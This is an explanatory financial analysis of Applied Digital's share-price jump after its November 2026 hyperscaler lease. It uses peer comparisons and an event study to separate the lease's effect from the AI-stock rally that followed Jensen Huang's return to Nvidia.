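# Applied Digital's share price jump after its $5.4 billion data center lease of November 2026

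## Applied Digital and its business before the announcement

On 23 November 2026 Applied Digital, a Dallas company that builds and rents out data centers, announced an 18-year lease with a large, unnamed cloud company. The lease is worth about $5.4 billion and covers 150 megawatts (MW) of capacity, due from the first half of 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*). The shares were up 23% that morning (Seyfferth, 2026, *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar*). They had lost most of that gain by the close on Tuesday, 24 November.

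Before the announcement, Applied Digital already had about $36 billion of similar leases, all signed since May 2025. Its shares had still fallen by almost three quarters from their May 2026 high.

### What the company does

Applied Digital's product is a building with a very large electricity supply. In the company's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, management says that power is scarce and that the main constraint on new capacity is securing electricity and a grid connection before demand arrives. Management thinks that controlling sites with secured power sets the company apart from many rivals.

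Applied Digital starts a project by securing land and a contract with a utility. Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Secures Power Deal With MDU Resources*, reported one such contract in June 2026, for MDU Resources to supply electricity to a 430 MW site in North Dakota. On sites like this, Applied Digital builds data centers of about 150 MW each to a standard design, and it expects each one to take 14 to 18 months.

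The tenant supplies the computers, which for AI are mostly racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Tenants pack them so densely that the buildings use liquid in a closed loop to carry the heat away. The landlord provides the building shell, power and cooling in return for rent over a very long period.

Applied Digital, which dates its founding to 2021, began by hosting bitcoin miners, who run specialized computers around the clock to earn newly issued coins. Like AI tenants, miners need large amounts of cheap electricity. Two of the mining sites still operate in North Dakota, with 106 MW at Jamestown and 180 MW at Ellendale. They serve a single customer, whose contract had about a year and a half left in mid-2026, and management expects mining to keep shrinking as a share of the company's business. The company also built its first AI campus in Ellendale.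 Several competitors, including IREN, Cipher Digital and TeraWulf, also moved from mining to AI, and their shares often rise and fall with Applied Digital's.

There was also a cloud business, which rents space in other landlords' data centers and sells access to its own computing equipment there. In May 2026 Applied Digital separated it into a listed company, ChronoScale, but kept about 97% of the equity, so ChronoScale's results still count in the group's accounts. (ChronoScale also came with a maker of exoskeletons, Ekso Bionics, which its board decided in June to sell.)

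### How the leases work

Applied Digital leases most of its AI capacity to hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud computing services, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It has not said which hyperscalers are its tenants.

All lease sizes below are in critical IT load, the power available to the tenant's computers. The grid connection has to be larger because it also supplies cooling and covers losses. When Applied Digital (2026) announced the lease for its Polaris Forge 3 campus, it gave 300 MW of critical IT load and about 430 MW of utility power. Headlines sometimes use the larger figure.

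The base term is the number of years the tenant initially commits to, before any renewal option. A take-or-pay clause requires the tenant to pay for delivered capacity even if it goes unused. Contracted revenue is the total rent the landlord expects over the base terms of its signed leases, and most of it is not yet earned.

Suppose a tenant leases 100 MW for a base term of 15 years at $150 million a year, with a right to renew for five more. The landlord's contracted revenue rises by $2.25 billion on the day of signing, though it may not have started construction and will collect no rent until the data halls are ready. If the tenant then uses only 60 MW, it still owes the full $150 million a year. The five extra years count toward the total only if the tenant renews.

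Applied Digital's 10-K describes its AI leases as non-cancellable, so a tenant that wants to leave for its own convenience must pay the full remaining value of the lease. Each lease also has two or three five-year renewal options. In June 2026 Applied Digital (2026) put the portfolio at about $36 billion over the base terms and $86 billion if tenants exercise every option, though no tenant has committed to the additional $50 billion.

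### The leases signed before November 2026

The 10-K lists five campuses. The dates below are those of signing or announcement.

| Date | Campus | Tenant, as described | Critical IT load | Base term | Contracted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May and 28 August 2025 | Polaris Forge 1, Ellendale, North Dakota | CoreWeave | 400 MW | 15 years | about $11.0 billion |
| 22 October 2025 | Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota | US-based investment-grade hyperscaler | 200 MW | 15 years | about $5.0 billion |
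| 23 April 2026 | Delta Forge 1, southern US | A second US-based hyperscaler, "high investment-grade" | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion |
| 20 May 2026 | Polaris Forge 3, northern US | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | 15 years | about $7.5 billion |
| 8 June 2026 | Delta Forge 2, southern US | Same tenant as Delta Forge 1 | 210 MW | 15 years | about $5.2 billion |
| **Total** | | | **1,410 MW** | | **about $36.2 billion** |

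CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs, signed the first leases. These covered 250 MW and about $7 billion, and a further 150 MW in August 2025 brought the total to $11 billion, according to a summary of the *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The hyperscaler at Polaris Forge 2 signed a lease in October. It also obtained a right of first refusal on another 800 MW at that campus, which lets it claim the space before other tenants without obliging it to do so (Total Telecom, 2025). The table excludes those 800 MW.

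Applied Digital's leases are with only three tenants. The tenant that signed at Delta Forge 1 signed two more leases within seven weeks, and its leases make up $20.2 billion of the $36.2 billion in contracted revenue, or about 56%. Before April 2026, less than a third of contracted revenue came from a tenant with an investment-grade credit rating (BBB-/Baa3 or higher), which signals a low risk of default. Applied Digital (2026) reported that the share rose to more than half with the Delta Forge 1 lease, and by June it was about 70%. The rest comes from CoreWeave.

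In the May release, chief executive Wes Cummins said the company was "actively marketing" more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of grid-connected power at new and existing sites. Investors who read this had reason to expect another lease at some point, but they could not tell its date, tenant or rent from the release.

### How much of it was running

Applied Digital had far less capacity in service than under contract. It completed the first 100 MW building at Polaris Forge 1 in November 2025, in two halves of 50 MW (Applied Digital, 2025). The next 75 MW followed on 1 July 2026, when the company reported 175 MW live at the campus (Applied Digital, 2026). Another 75 MW brought the total to 250 MW by early October, according to *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Stock Surges* (Prior, 2026).

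That is about 18% of the 1,410 MW, and all of it serves CoreWeave. The company said it had delivered these phases on schedule, but the tenant that accounted for more than half of the contracted revenue had no building yet. At the time of the 10-K, management expected Polaris Forge 2 to open its first halls in the second half of 2026, Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 to start in 2027, and Delta Forge 2 to follow in early 2028. A tenant has no capacity to pay for until its hall is ready, so most of the $36 billion depended on unfinished construction.

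24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026) reported revenue of $341.9 million for the quarter to the end of August 2026, against the $125 million that analysts expected. AI hosting supplied $262.6 million of it, but much of that can't have been rent. The CoreWeave leases average roughly $1.8 million per MW per year, so 175 MW would yield about $80 million a quarter, though the rent may vary from year to year. The rest probably came from fit-out services (preparing halls for a tenant's equipment), which the report says rose sharply. Income from fitting out a hall ends when the hall is finished.

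### The shares before the announcement

Investors had favored the AI strategy early. Reuters reported that by the day of the Polaris Forge 2 lease in October 2025, the shares had risen more than 325% that year. They reached a 52-week high of $49.65 in May 2026, according to Prior. At that price, the 291 million shares outstanding in late July would give a market capitalization (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) of about $14.5 billion.

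Applied Digital's shares closed at $46.59 on 18 June, ten days after the Delta Forge 2 lease, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Digital (APLD) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026). By late September they had fallen to $26.25. Williams (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Falls 6.6%*, reported a further drop to $24.53 on 28 September.

Commentators in the autumn mostly explained what came after this first loss of $20 a share, and the summer slide is harder to explain. Around the end of September, the broker Rothschild & Co Redburn began covering the company with a neutral rating, and the shares fell 5.2%. Its analyst, Alex Haissl, doubted whether Applied Digital could build on time, obtain the power and turn its pipeline of sites into leases. Prior also mentions that worries about interest rates and inflation, which both affect companies that borrow to build, were weighing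 on the whole sector.

Construction progress and quarterly results lifted Applied Digital's shares only briefly. The shares gained about 4% when the Ellendale campus reached 250 MW. On Monday 5 October they fell 4%, and IREN and Cipher Digital also fell, while the broader market rose (Moadel, 2026, *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online*). On 7 October, the day the quarterly results came out, the shares closed at $23.81 and then rose about 3% in after-hours trading (Pawar, 2026, *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*). By 26 October they were at $17.83, a quarter below that close (Rich, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Shares Down 2.3%*).

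Applied Digital's shares rose 9.8% to $17.81 on November 3 (Rich, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Up 9.8%*, 2026). Two days later they were down 12% during the session, at $14.04, which put the company's market capitalization at about $4.2 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.1% Today*, 2026). Such swings were common for the stock. Prior counted 98 days in the year to early October on which it moved by more than 5%, or about two trading days in every five.

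Writing on 16 November, Moadel (2026), in *Applied Digital Is Down 41% This Year*, attributed the fall to a nervous market for AI stocks and to the company's construction deadlines, its reliance on CoreWeave as a tenant and the cost of its debt. These explanations are plausible and fit the way the shares moved with their peers, but Moadel did not measure how much of the fall each one caused.

The size of the contract book can't explain the decline. Applied Digital had about $36 billion in signed leases in both June and November, but its market value fell over that period from more than $13 billion to less than a third of that. The shares opened at $13.30 on Friday 20 November, the last trading day before the announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.8% Today* (2026).

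## The share price and the AI stock rally of 23 November

Applied Digital's shares fell about 18% on Friday 20 November, rose about 20% on Monday 23 November, the day of the lease announcement, and fell about 12% on Tuesday. Over the three days they lost about 13%. AI stocks in general moved in the same direction as Applied Digital on each of those days.

### The price day by day

Scott reported the moves on Friday and Monday and gave Tuesday's close as $12.22. Sirois (2026) gave a Monday evening price of $13.82 in *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option*. That is probably the closing price or within a few cents of it, because it fits the percentage fall that other writers gave for Tuesday.

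Friday's close is calculated from later prices and percentage gains. At Monday's peak of $14.44, the shares were up about 26%, which implies a Friday close of about $11.46. The 20% gain to $13.82 implies about $11.52. The table uses $11.50, and Thursday's close is calculated from that figure. Prices marked "about" are calculated in this way, and all times are New York time.

| Time | Price | Change from previous close |
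|---|---|---|
| Friday 13 November, close | $15.97 | −5.8% |
| Thursday 19 November, close | about $14.00 | |
| Friday 20 November, open | $13.30 | about −5% |
| Friday, 12:20 p.m. | $11.60 | about −17% |
| Friday, close | about $11.50 | about −18% |
| Monday 23 November, 8:06 a.m., before the open | about $13.20 | +15% |
| Monday, around 10 a.m. | about $14.15 | +23% |
| Monday, high | $14.44 | about +26% |
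| Monday, close | $13.82 | about +20% |
| Tuesday 24 November, around 3 p.m. | $12.28 | −11% |
| Tuesday, close | $12.22 | about −12% |

The shares lost about $2.50 on Friday and regained about $2.30 of that on Monday. (A share that falls 18% has to rise 22% to recover.) On Tuesday the shares lost $1.60, which left about 70 cents of Monday's gain, or a little under a third.

Equibles' *APLD · Applied Digital Corp*, a page of market data from mid-November, lists 302 million shares. With that many shares, Monday's rise added about $700 million to the company's market capitalization, and about $220 million of that gain remained on Tuesday evening.

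The shares rose by a fifth on Monday but still closed below their lowest close in the 52 weeks to 13 November, which was $14.17 according to Equibles.

The share price was still swinging widely in November, as it usually did. In the two weeks to 13 November, the gap between the day's high and low was typically about 11% of the share price. Over the three months to that date, investors traded an average of about 22 million shares a day, or 7% of all the company's shares.

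By mid-November, short sellers had borrowed and sold 61.4 million Applied Digital shares, about a fifth of the total, hoping to buy them back later for less. When a price jumps, short sellers who want to limit their losses have to buy shares, which can push the price up further. This may have added to Monday's rise, but the count of borrowed shares predates the announcement and can't show whether it did.

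### The selloff before the rally

AI stocks had been falling for about six weeks by 20 November. Hilotin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* that the selloff had brought the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, close to a bear market. A bear market usually means a fall of 20% from the last peak.

The selloff began with worries about money. Traders had become increasingly concerned about how much AI spending was funded by debt, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). Investors also doubted that the spending would earn enough to justify itself. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in early November, investors expected stronger political opposition to data centers (AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026)). Applied Digital borrows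 money to build data centers, so these worries applied to it directly.

The company's shares fell 12% on 5 November, one of the worst days of this period. 24/7 Wall St. showed the Nasdaq 100 down 5.7% that day.

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which he had co-founded. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the board at first ruled out bringing Huang back.

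Investors treated Huang's departure as bad news for other companies as well as Nvidia. Some analysts expected tighter export controls and closer regulatory scrutiny, which could reduce Nvidia's revenue. Morningstar reported that others thought a successor might make fewer deals. Nvidia has ties to many of the companies building AI infrastructure, and investors were unsure how those companies would fare without Huang. CoreWeave, then Applied Digital's only paying AI tenant, was one of the cloud companies expanding their use of Nvidia's equipment.

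Share prices fell sharply in the week after the resignation, 16 to 20 November. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 8.6% in its worst week since April 2025, and Nvidia lost nearly 23%, according to Hilotin. The Nasdaq index had its largest weekly fall on record in points. Applied Digital's shares fell 28%, from $15.97 to about $11.50.

Huang's exit made an existing slide worse. Ben Barringer, head of technology research at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot, told Dow Jones that it had "poured petrol on an already volatile AI trade". Applied Digital's shares had already fallen 29%, from $23.81 on 7 October to $16.95 on 12 November, and they fell another 32% in the next six trading days.

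Nearly half of this second fall came on Friday 20 November. By 12:20 p.m. Applied Digital was 12.8% below its opening price, and 24/7 Wall St. listed falls of 13.1% at Cipher Digital, 11.6% at IREN and 10.8% at the bitcoin miner MARA. The Nasdaq 100 was down about 3.5% and the S&P 500 about 2%. According to a headline on the same page, AI and data center stocks opened weak because of disappointing cloud earnings. Because the four companies' shares fell by similar amounts, news about Applied Digital alone is unlikely to have caused the drop.

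### Huang's return

On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had unanimously reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director, with immediate effect. The announcement interrupted the selloff that had followed his resignation. Investors, business leaders and politicians had pressed for his return, and a public petition had reportedly gathered more than 180,000 signatures. President Donald Trump, who took credit for securing the deal, told CNBC that the stock market's reaction to the resignation had "probably" played a part in the decision to push for it.

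Nvidia's news and the lease both came out before the US market opened at 9:30 a.m. 东方财富网's *数据中心基础设施企业Applied Digital股价涨幅扩大至15%* (2026), a bulletin on a Chinese financial site time-stamped 21:06 in Beijing (8:06 a.m. in New York), reported that Applied Digital's gain had widened to 15% and mentioned the deal with a hyperscaler. Seyfferth's article on the lease was published at 10:03 a.m. New York time on a German site that also ran a headline about Nvidia rising more than 25% in premarket trading on Huang's return.

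It is unclear which announcement came first, so even the 15% gain before the open may have been partly a reaction to Huang. Investors had both pieces of news by the time regular trading began.

The table shows how far the rally spread. All the figures except Applied Digital's come from the Dow Jones report that Morningstar published at 3:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the market closed.

| Index or company | What it is | Change on 23 November | Measured |
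|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Stock index with many technology companies | +6.9% | Late afternoon |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Index of chip companies | +13% | Late afternoon |
| Nvidia | AI chips | +31% | Late afternoon |
| Dell Technologies | Servers and computers | +21% | Late afternoon |
| CoreWeave | AI cloud, tenant of Applied Digital | +20% | Late afternoon |
| **Applied Digital** | **Data center landlord** | **about +20%** | **Close** |
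| Nebius | AI cloud | +19% | Late afternoon |
| Micron Technology | Memory chips | +18% | Late afternoon |
| Intel | Chips | +14% | Late afternoon |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | +12% | Late afternoon |
| Caterpillar | Machinery and generators | +7.1% | Late afternoon |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler, owner of Google | +6.2% | Late afternoon |
| Advanced Micro Devices | Chips | +5.7% | Late afternoon |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | +5.6% | Late afternoon |
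| Amazon | Hyperscaler | +3.7% | Late afternoon |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +2.6% | Late afternoon |
| Broadcom | Chips | +2.2% | Late afternoon |
| Anthropic | AI models | −3.8% | Late afternoon |

Nvidia's gain was worth about $976 billion. The next largest rises in the report were at Dell, which sells servers containing Nvidia's chips, and at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power. Applied Digital's gain was in the same range, although neither CoreWeave nor Nebius was in the report because of a new lease.

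Microsoft and Amazon rose much less. They have large businesses outside AI, so their value depends less on the AI buildout. Anthropic, which had just listed its shares, fell while traders were still looking for a stable price.

The gains were larger in the morning than at the end of the day. CoreWeave was up 26.7% in the morning and 20% by late afternoon. *What Jensen Huang's return means for Nvidia* (Revell, 2026) reported that Nvidia was up about 34% in the morning. Nvidia's gain was about 32% in the early afternoon and 31% near the close. Applied Digital's gain shrank from 26% to 20%, which was not unusual and almost matched CoreWeave's decline. Reports give Applied Digital's gain as 23%, 26% or 20% mostly because the writers checked the price at different times.

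Nvidia's 31% gain made up all of its loss from the week of 16 to 20 November, while Applied Digital regained only about half of its loss from that week, even with a new lease to report.

Some investors doubted on Monday that the rally would last. James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, thought more selling might follow and said Huang's return "doesn't answer the big questions investors were grappling with", AsiaOne reported. Those questions were how companies would pay for data centers and whether the buildings would earn enough. The California attorney general's office said Huang's reinstatement did not remove the need to investigate what Nvidia had told investors about its ties to China.

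### Tuesday's fall and the price since

AI stocks lost part of their gains on Tuesday 24 November. Moadel (2026), in *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month*, described a decline across AI infrastructure companies and named no new event as the cause. Investors may have been taking profits after an exceptional day, or they may have returned to the worries that St. Aubin had listed.

The selling was heaviest in technology. In the index figures shown with Moadel's article, the Nasdaq 100 was down 2.4% and the S&P 500 was down 1%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, were both up about half a percent. The Nasdaq 100 had risen more than 6% on Monday, so at that point it had kept more than half of its gain, while Applied Digital kept less than a third of its own.

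Concerns specific to Applied Digital may have added to Tuesday's fall. Scott thought investors were preoccupied with how the company would pay for construction, and two brokers lowered their price targets for the shares on Monday and Tuesday. But by Scott's figures, Applied Digital fell 14% and CoreWeave fell 15% over the week to Tuesday's close. That similarity favors Moadel's explanation, although CoreWeave also depends heavily on borrowed money, so a general fear about debt could have pulled both shares down.

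The falls varied more over a longer period. In the month to Tuesday afternoon, Applied Digital lost 33%, IREN 48% and CoreWeave 22%, according to Moadel. IREN sells computing power directly, whereas Applied Digital acts mainly as a landlord. Applied Digital had closed at $18.25 on 23 October, so even Monday's high of $14.44 was about a fifth below its price a month earlier.

On 5 December, Prior reported that the shares were still down 46% from a year earlier. Equibles had put the one-year fall at 31% on 13 November, when the price was $15.97. The larger figure does not necessarily mean that the price kept falling after 24 November, because the two one-year periods began on different dates and the shares moved a great deal in late 2025.

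## How much of the gain the lease can explain

Applied Digital announced its lease on the morning that Huang's return lifted almost every AI stock. Isolating the lease's effect requires estimating how far the shares would have risen without it. Economists' standard method for this, the event study, works badly when two pieces of news arrive together. A comparison with similar companies works better here, and by that measure the lease explains little of the gain.

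### The event study

An event study compares a stock's return on the day of some news with the return that its usual behavior would lead one to expect. Economists call the difference the abnormal return. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, a standard guide to the method, sets out the usual version:

**abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)**

Beta is the percentage by which the stock typically moves when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the stock's typical return on a day when the market is flat, and for most stocks it is close to zero. If a stock has an alpha of zero and a beta of 2, and the market rises 3%, the stock's expected return is 6%. If the stock rises 10% instead, the abnormal return is the remaining 4%, which the researcher credits to the company's news.

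Researchers estimate alpha and beta from a period before the news, such as the previous 120 trading days, so that the stock's reaction to the news doesn't distort the estimates. They plot each day's stock return against the market's return and fit a straight line through the points. Beta is the line's slope, and alpha is its height where the market return is zero. The scatter of the points around the line gives the margin of error.

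The abnormal return includes any price movement the formula fails to predict, whatever caused it. Huang's reinstatement moved the share prices of AI infrastructure companies much more than those of the average large company, so a market index captures only part of its effect. The rest would look like an effect of the lease. Researchers often drop cases with two simultaneous events, or they average over so many announcements that unrelated news cancels out. MacKinlay's example pools 600 earnings announcements from 30 companies. Applied Digital's case involves only one company and one day, so the best remedy is to look at companies that were affected by the Huang news but announced no lease.

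### Similar companies on the same day

Figures in International Business Times' *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%* (2026) put Friday's close at $11.49, which makes Monday's gain 20.3% at the close.

CoreWeave and Nebius had gained an average of 19.5% by late that afternoon. Subtracting that average from Applied Digital's gain leaves 0.8 percentage points that the lease can explain, or about $30 million of market capitalization.

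The same subtraction with the reported high of $14.44 leaves about 6 points, but it compares a morning price for Applied Digital with afternoon prices for the other companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Falls 12.5% Today* (2026) includes prices from 9:50 a.m. on Monday, 20 minutes after the open. Applied Digital was then at $14.83, up 29.1%, so the day's high was above the widely quoted $14.44. CoreWeave was up 27.2% and IREN 30.8%, so the lease can explain almost none of Applied Digital's gain at that hour either.

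Closing prices are the fairest comparison. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026), IREN closed 23.5% higher and CoreWeave 22.4%, both larger gains than Applied Digital's. The table adds two days on which Applied Digital announced no lease. Friday's falls come from the same site's *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026), and the gains of 30 November come from its *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Jumps 12.1% Today* (2026). The two-day figures use the Tuesday afternoon prices in Moadel's article.

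| Period | Applied Digital | CoreWeave | IREN | Applied Digital minus the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 November, close | −17.8% | −12.0% | −18.0% | −2.8 points |
| **Monday 23 November, 9:50 a.m.** | **+29.1%** | **+27.2%** | **+30.8%** | **+0.1 points** |
| **Monday 23 November, close** | **+20.3%** | **+22.4%** | **+23.5%** | **−2.7 points** |
| **Friday's close to Tuesday, about 3 p.m.** | **+6.9%** | **+7.1%** | **+8.8%** | **−1.1 points** |
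| Monday 30 November, 3 p.m. | +8.1% | +10.9% | +11.2% | −2.9 points |

Applied Digital trailed the other two by almost three points at Monday's close, about as much as on the days without a lease. The day of the $5.4 billion announcement therefore doesn't stand out in the last column.

The estimate of the lease's effect depends on which companies are used for comparison. Cipher Digital closed at $5.44 on Friday and was at $5.33 late on Tuesday morning, a loss of 2%, while Applied Digital was still up about 7%. If Cipher were the only comparison, the estimated effect would be about 9 percentage points. Cipher may have fallen for reasons of its own, but a comparison group of two or three volatile stocks can't rule out an effect of that size.

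The lease could also have raised the other companies' share prices. A hyperscaler that pays more for space at one data center may pay more at the next, which would help IREN, so subtracting IREN's gain would remove part of the lease's effect. But the lease probably didn't cause much of the rally. Dell rose 20.9% and Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect processors inside data centers, rose 23.2%, though neither had much to gain from Applied Digital's rent.

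### The hour before the open

The best evidence that the lease had a large effect comes from before the market opened. The Chinese bulletin that reported Applied Digital up 15% carried a time of 8:06 a.m., and 24/7 Wall St. lists Nvidia's press release about Huang at 8:55 a.m. If both times are right, and traders had not yet heard that Huang was coming back, the lease may have produced most of that 15%.

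But the other AI companies then jumped, and Applied Digital didn't keep its lead. CoreWeave was up 27% by 9:50. A 15% gain from the lease plus a further 27% would have put Applied Digital up about 46%, but it was up 29%. Either the news about Huang had already leaked by 8:06, or investors quickly stopped paying extra for the lease. The prices of CoreWeave and IREN at 8:06 would show which. Few shares trade before the open, so a few eager buyers can also move the price sharply but briefly.

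### The Nasdaq as a yardstick

The textbook version of the event study requires a beta. A line fitted to seven trading days in March and April 2026 gives Applied Digital a beta of 4.1 to the Nasdaq Composite, an index of more than 3,000 stocks. The share prices come from Investing.com's *Applied Digital Corp (APLD)* (2026), and the index levels come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *NASDAQ Composite (NASDAQCOM)* (2026) and from StatMuse (2026).

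This beta is estimated from only seven days of returns, far fewer than the 120 in MacKinlay's guide, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 6. The fitted alpha is −2% a day, which mostly reflects one very bad week in March, so the calculations below set it to zero.

On 23 November the Nasdaq 100 closed up 6.1%. With a beta of 4.1, Applied Digital should have risen about 25% on the market's move alone, which is 5 points more than it did. (The broader Composite was up 6.9% late in the afternoon, and that figure would raise the prediction to 28%.)

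Other betas lead to very different estimates. Google lists a beta of 5.99 but doesn't give the index or the period. A cruder method is to divide the stock's move by the Nasdaq 100's on a single November day with no lease announcement. That ratio was 3.8 on Friday 20 November, when the stock fell 17.8% and the index 4.6%, but only about 2.1 on 5 November.

| Beta | Where it comes from | Predicted rise on 23 November | Left for the lease |
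|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Moves on 5 November | 13% | +7 points |
| 3.8 | Moves on 20 November | 23% | −3 points |
| 4.1 | Seven days in March and April | 25% | −5 points |
| 6.0 | Google | 36% | −16 points |

Any beta above about 3.4 leaves nothing for the lease.

The true figure was probably high in November. International Business Times put Applied Digital's debt at 124% of its market value. When a company owes that much, the shareholders' stake is a small part of the value of the business, so a small change in what investors think the buildings are worth causes a large change in the share price. The shares had lost about half their value since late March, which made the shareholders' part smaller still.

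However, the Nasdaq 100's 6% rise on 23 November was unusually concentrated in Nvidia, which rose far more than other large members such as Microsoft and Amazon. On an ordinary day, a rise of that size would mean large gains at many more companies. A beta estimated from ordinary days may therefore overstate how much Applied Digital would have risen without the lease and understate the lease's effect, so the comparison with CoreWeave and IREN deserves more weight than the table of betas.

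### From Friday to Tuesday

Applied Digital's shares rose 6.4% from Friday's close to Tuesday's close, a period that includes both Monday's jump and Tuesday's retreat. At about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, when prices for all three companies are available, its gain since Friday's close was slightly smaller than CoreWeave's and IREN's.

A lasting lease effect of 10 points would have been easy to see in those figures. CoreWeave, which had no new lease, did as well as Applied Digital between Friday evening and Tuesday afternoon. The Nasdaq 100 rose about 4% over the two days, so a beta of 4.1 predicts a gain of about 16% for Applied Digital, which gained about 10 points less than that.

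Between Thursday's close and Tuesday afternoon, a period that includes Friday's fall, CoreWeave lost about 6%, IREN 11% and Applied Digital 12%.

### The margin of error

All of these estimates are uncertain because Applied Digital's shares swing widely even without an announcement. Equibles put the shares' volatility at 104% a year. Dividing that by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation, or typical distance from the average return, of about 6.5%. The closing prices in YCharts' *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)* (2026) give 4.6% for September and early October, a calmer period.

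An event study can remove the part of these swings that comes from the market. In the seven-day estimate, the remaining swings have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. By the usual rule of two standard deviations, an abnormal return has to exceed about 9 points to stand out from ordinary daily swings. If the lease added 5 points on Monday, this method would probably not detect it.

The Friday-to-Tuesday estimate accounts better for the rebound, but it is less precise because a longer window includes more unrelated news. Over two days, the threshold rises to about 12 points.

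### Share price reactions to earlier leases

Applied Digital announced most of its earlier leases on days without a shock like Huang's return. The table lists four of those announcements and the new one. The third column shows how much each lease added to the company's existing contracted revenue.

| Announced | Rent over the base term | Increase in contracted revenue | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
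| 2 June 2025, CoreWeave | about $7 billion | First AI leases | Up by nearly half that day |
| 22 October 2025, Polaris Forge 2 | about $5.0 billion | 45% | +4% before the open |
| 23 April 2026, Delta Forge 1 | about $7.5 billion | 47% | +12.1% at the close |
| 8 June 2026, Delta Forge 2 | about $5.2 billion | 17% | +7.8% |
| **23 November 2026** | **about $5.4 billion** | **15%** | **+20.3% at the close, in a rally** |

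Applied Digital's first leases changed it from a company that hosted bitcoin miners into one that leases data centers for AI, and no later lease could change the business as much. Kachwala reported the share price reaction in October for Reuters, and Prior reported the one in June 2026.

The April lease is the best test because the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.9% that day. With a beta of 4.1, Applied Digital's shares would have been expected to fall almost 4%. They rose 12.1%, an abnormal return of about 16 percentage points, well outside the margin of error. Trading volume rose to 55 million shares from 17 million the day before.

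The shares lost part of the April gain the next day, falling 3.8% while the Nasdaq rose 1.6%. Over the two days they gained 7.9%, and the abnormal return shrank to about 5 percentage points. The lease day also had only the third-largest gain in the 22 trading days from 25 March, behind rises of 15.6% on 31 March and 14.0% on 14 April.

The June 2026 lease is the closest match in size, since it added 17% to contracted revenue and the new one added 15%. If investors had responded to the new lease as they did to the June one, it would have contributed roughly 8 percentage points of November's 20% gain. This is only a rough guide, because the June figure includes the effect of any broader market move that day.

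### Could the lease have mattered more?

The new lease works out to $2.0 million per MW per year, which Scott calculated is about 20% more than the earlier hyperscaler deals. On 150 MW, the difference is about $50 million a year. If Applied Digital can also charge the higher rent for the space it has yet to lease, the news could be worth more than this one contract.

Investors already knew most of this, though. Management had said that rent increases on expansion leases could be "definitely north of 15%", as Sirois noted. On the October earnings call, it had set a target of 250 MW of such leases by the end of 2026, according to Equibles. A share price should respond only to news that surprises investors. Here, the surprises were a rent increase a few percentage points above 15% and a signed lease for 150 of the 250 MW.

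The tenant's credit rating is the second reason to expect a larger effect. The lease raised the investment-grade share of contracted revenue to about 75%, which makes Applied Digital less dependent on CoreWeave. But the share had risen much more in April. If investors had cared a lot about the further increase, Applied Digital should have outperformed CoreWeave on Monday, but it rose two percentage points less.

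The low share price is a stronger argument, because a lease worth a fixed sum should move a low-priced stock by a larger percentage. In April the shares gained $3.92 on the day of the announcement and were still up $2.55 two days later. The new lease carries 72% as much rent as the April lease. If investors had valued that rent at the same rate, the lease would have added between $1.84 and $2.82 a share, or 16% to 25% of Friday's closing price. In that case, it could explain all of Monday's gain.

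But then the shares should have risen by that amount on top of the sector's rally. CoreWeave and IREN gained about 23% with no such lease, so Applied Digital should have gained at least 40%, but it gained half of that. Investors evidently valued a signed lease much less in November than they had in April. They may have expected this one or worried about the cost of another building.

A share price that has fallen sharply can also rebound without a lease, as IREN's did on Monday. In February 2026, Applied Digital's shares fell 14.1% and 11.7% on consecutive days and then rose 25.5% on 6 February, according to Investing.com. The company signed no AI lease between October 2025 and April 2026.

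### A range for the lease's effect

The lease probably contributed between 0 and 8 percentage points of the 20.3% gain at Monday's close, or up to about $280 million of market capitalization. The lower part of that range is more likely, because CoreWeave and IREN did at least as well as Applied Digital on Monday and over the two days to Tuesday afternoon.

The upper end is a judgment, close to the reaction to the similar lease in June, the 7 points left over with the lowest beta, and the 9 points that the comparison with Cipher suggests. The lease could also have had a small negative effect, since it commits the company to raising more money. The evidence does not support crediting the lease with the full 20%, or with the 26% in the headlines.

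## What the $5.4 billion of contracted revenue consists of

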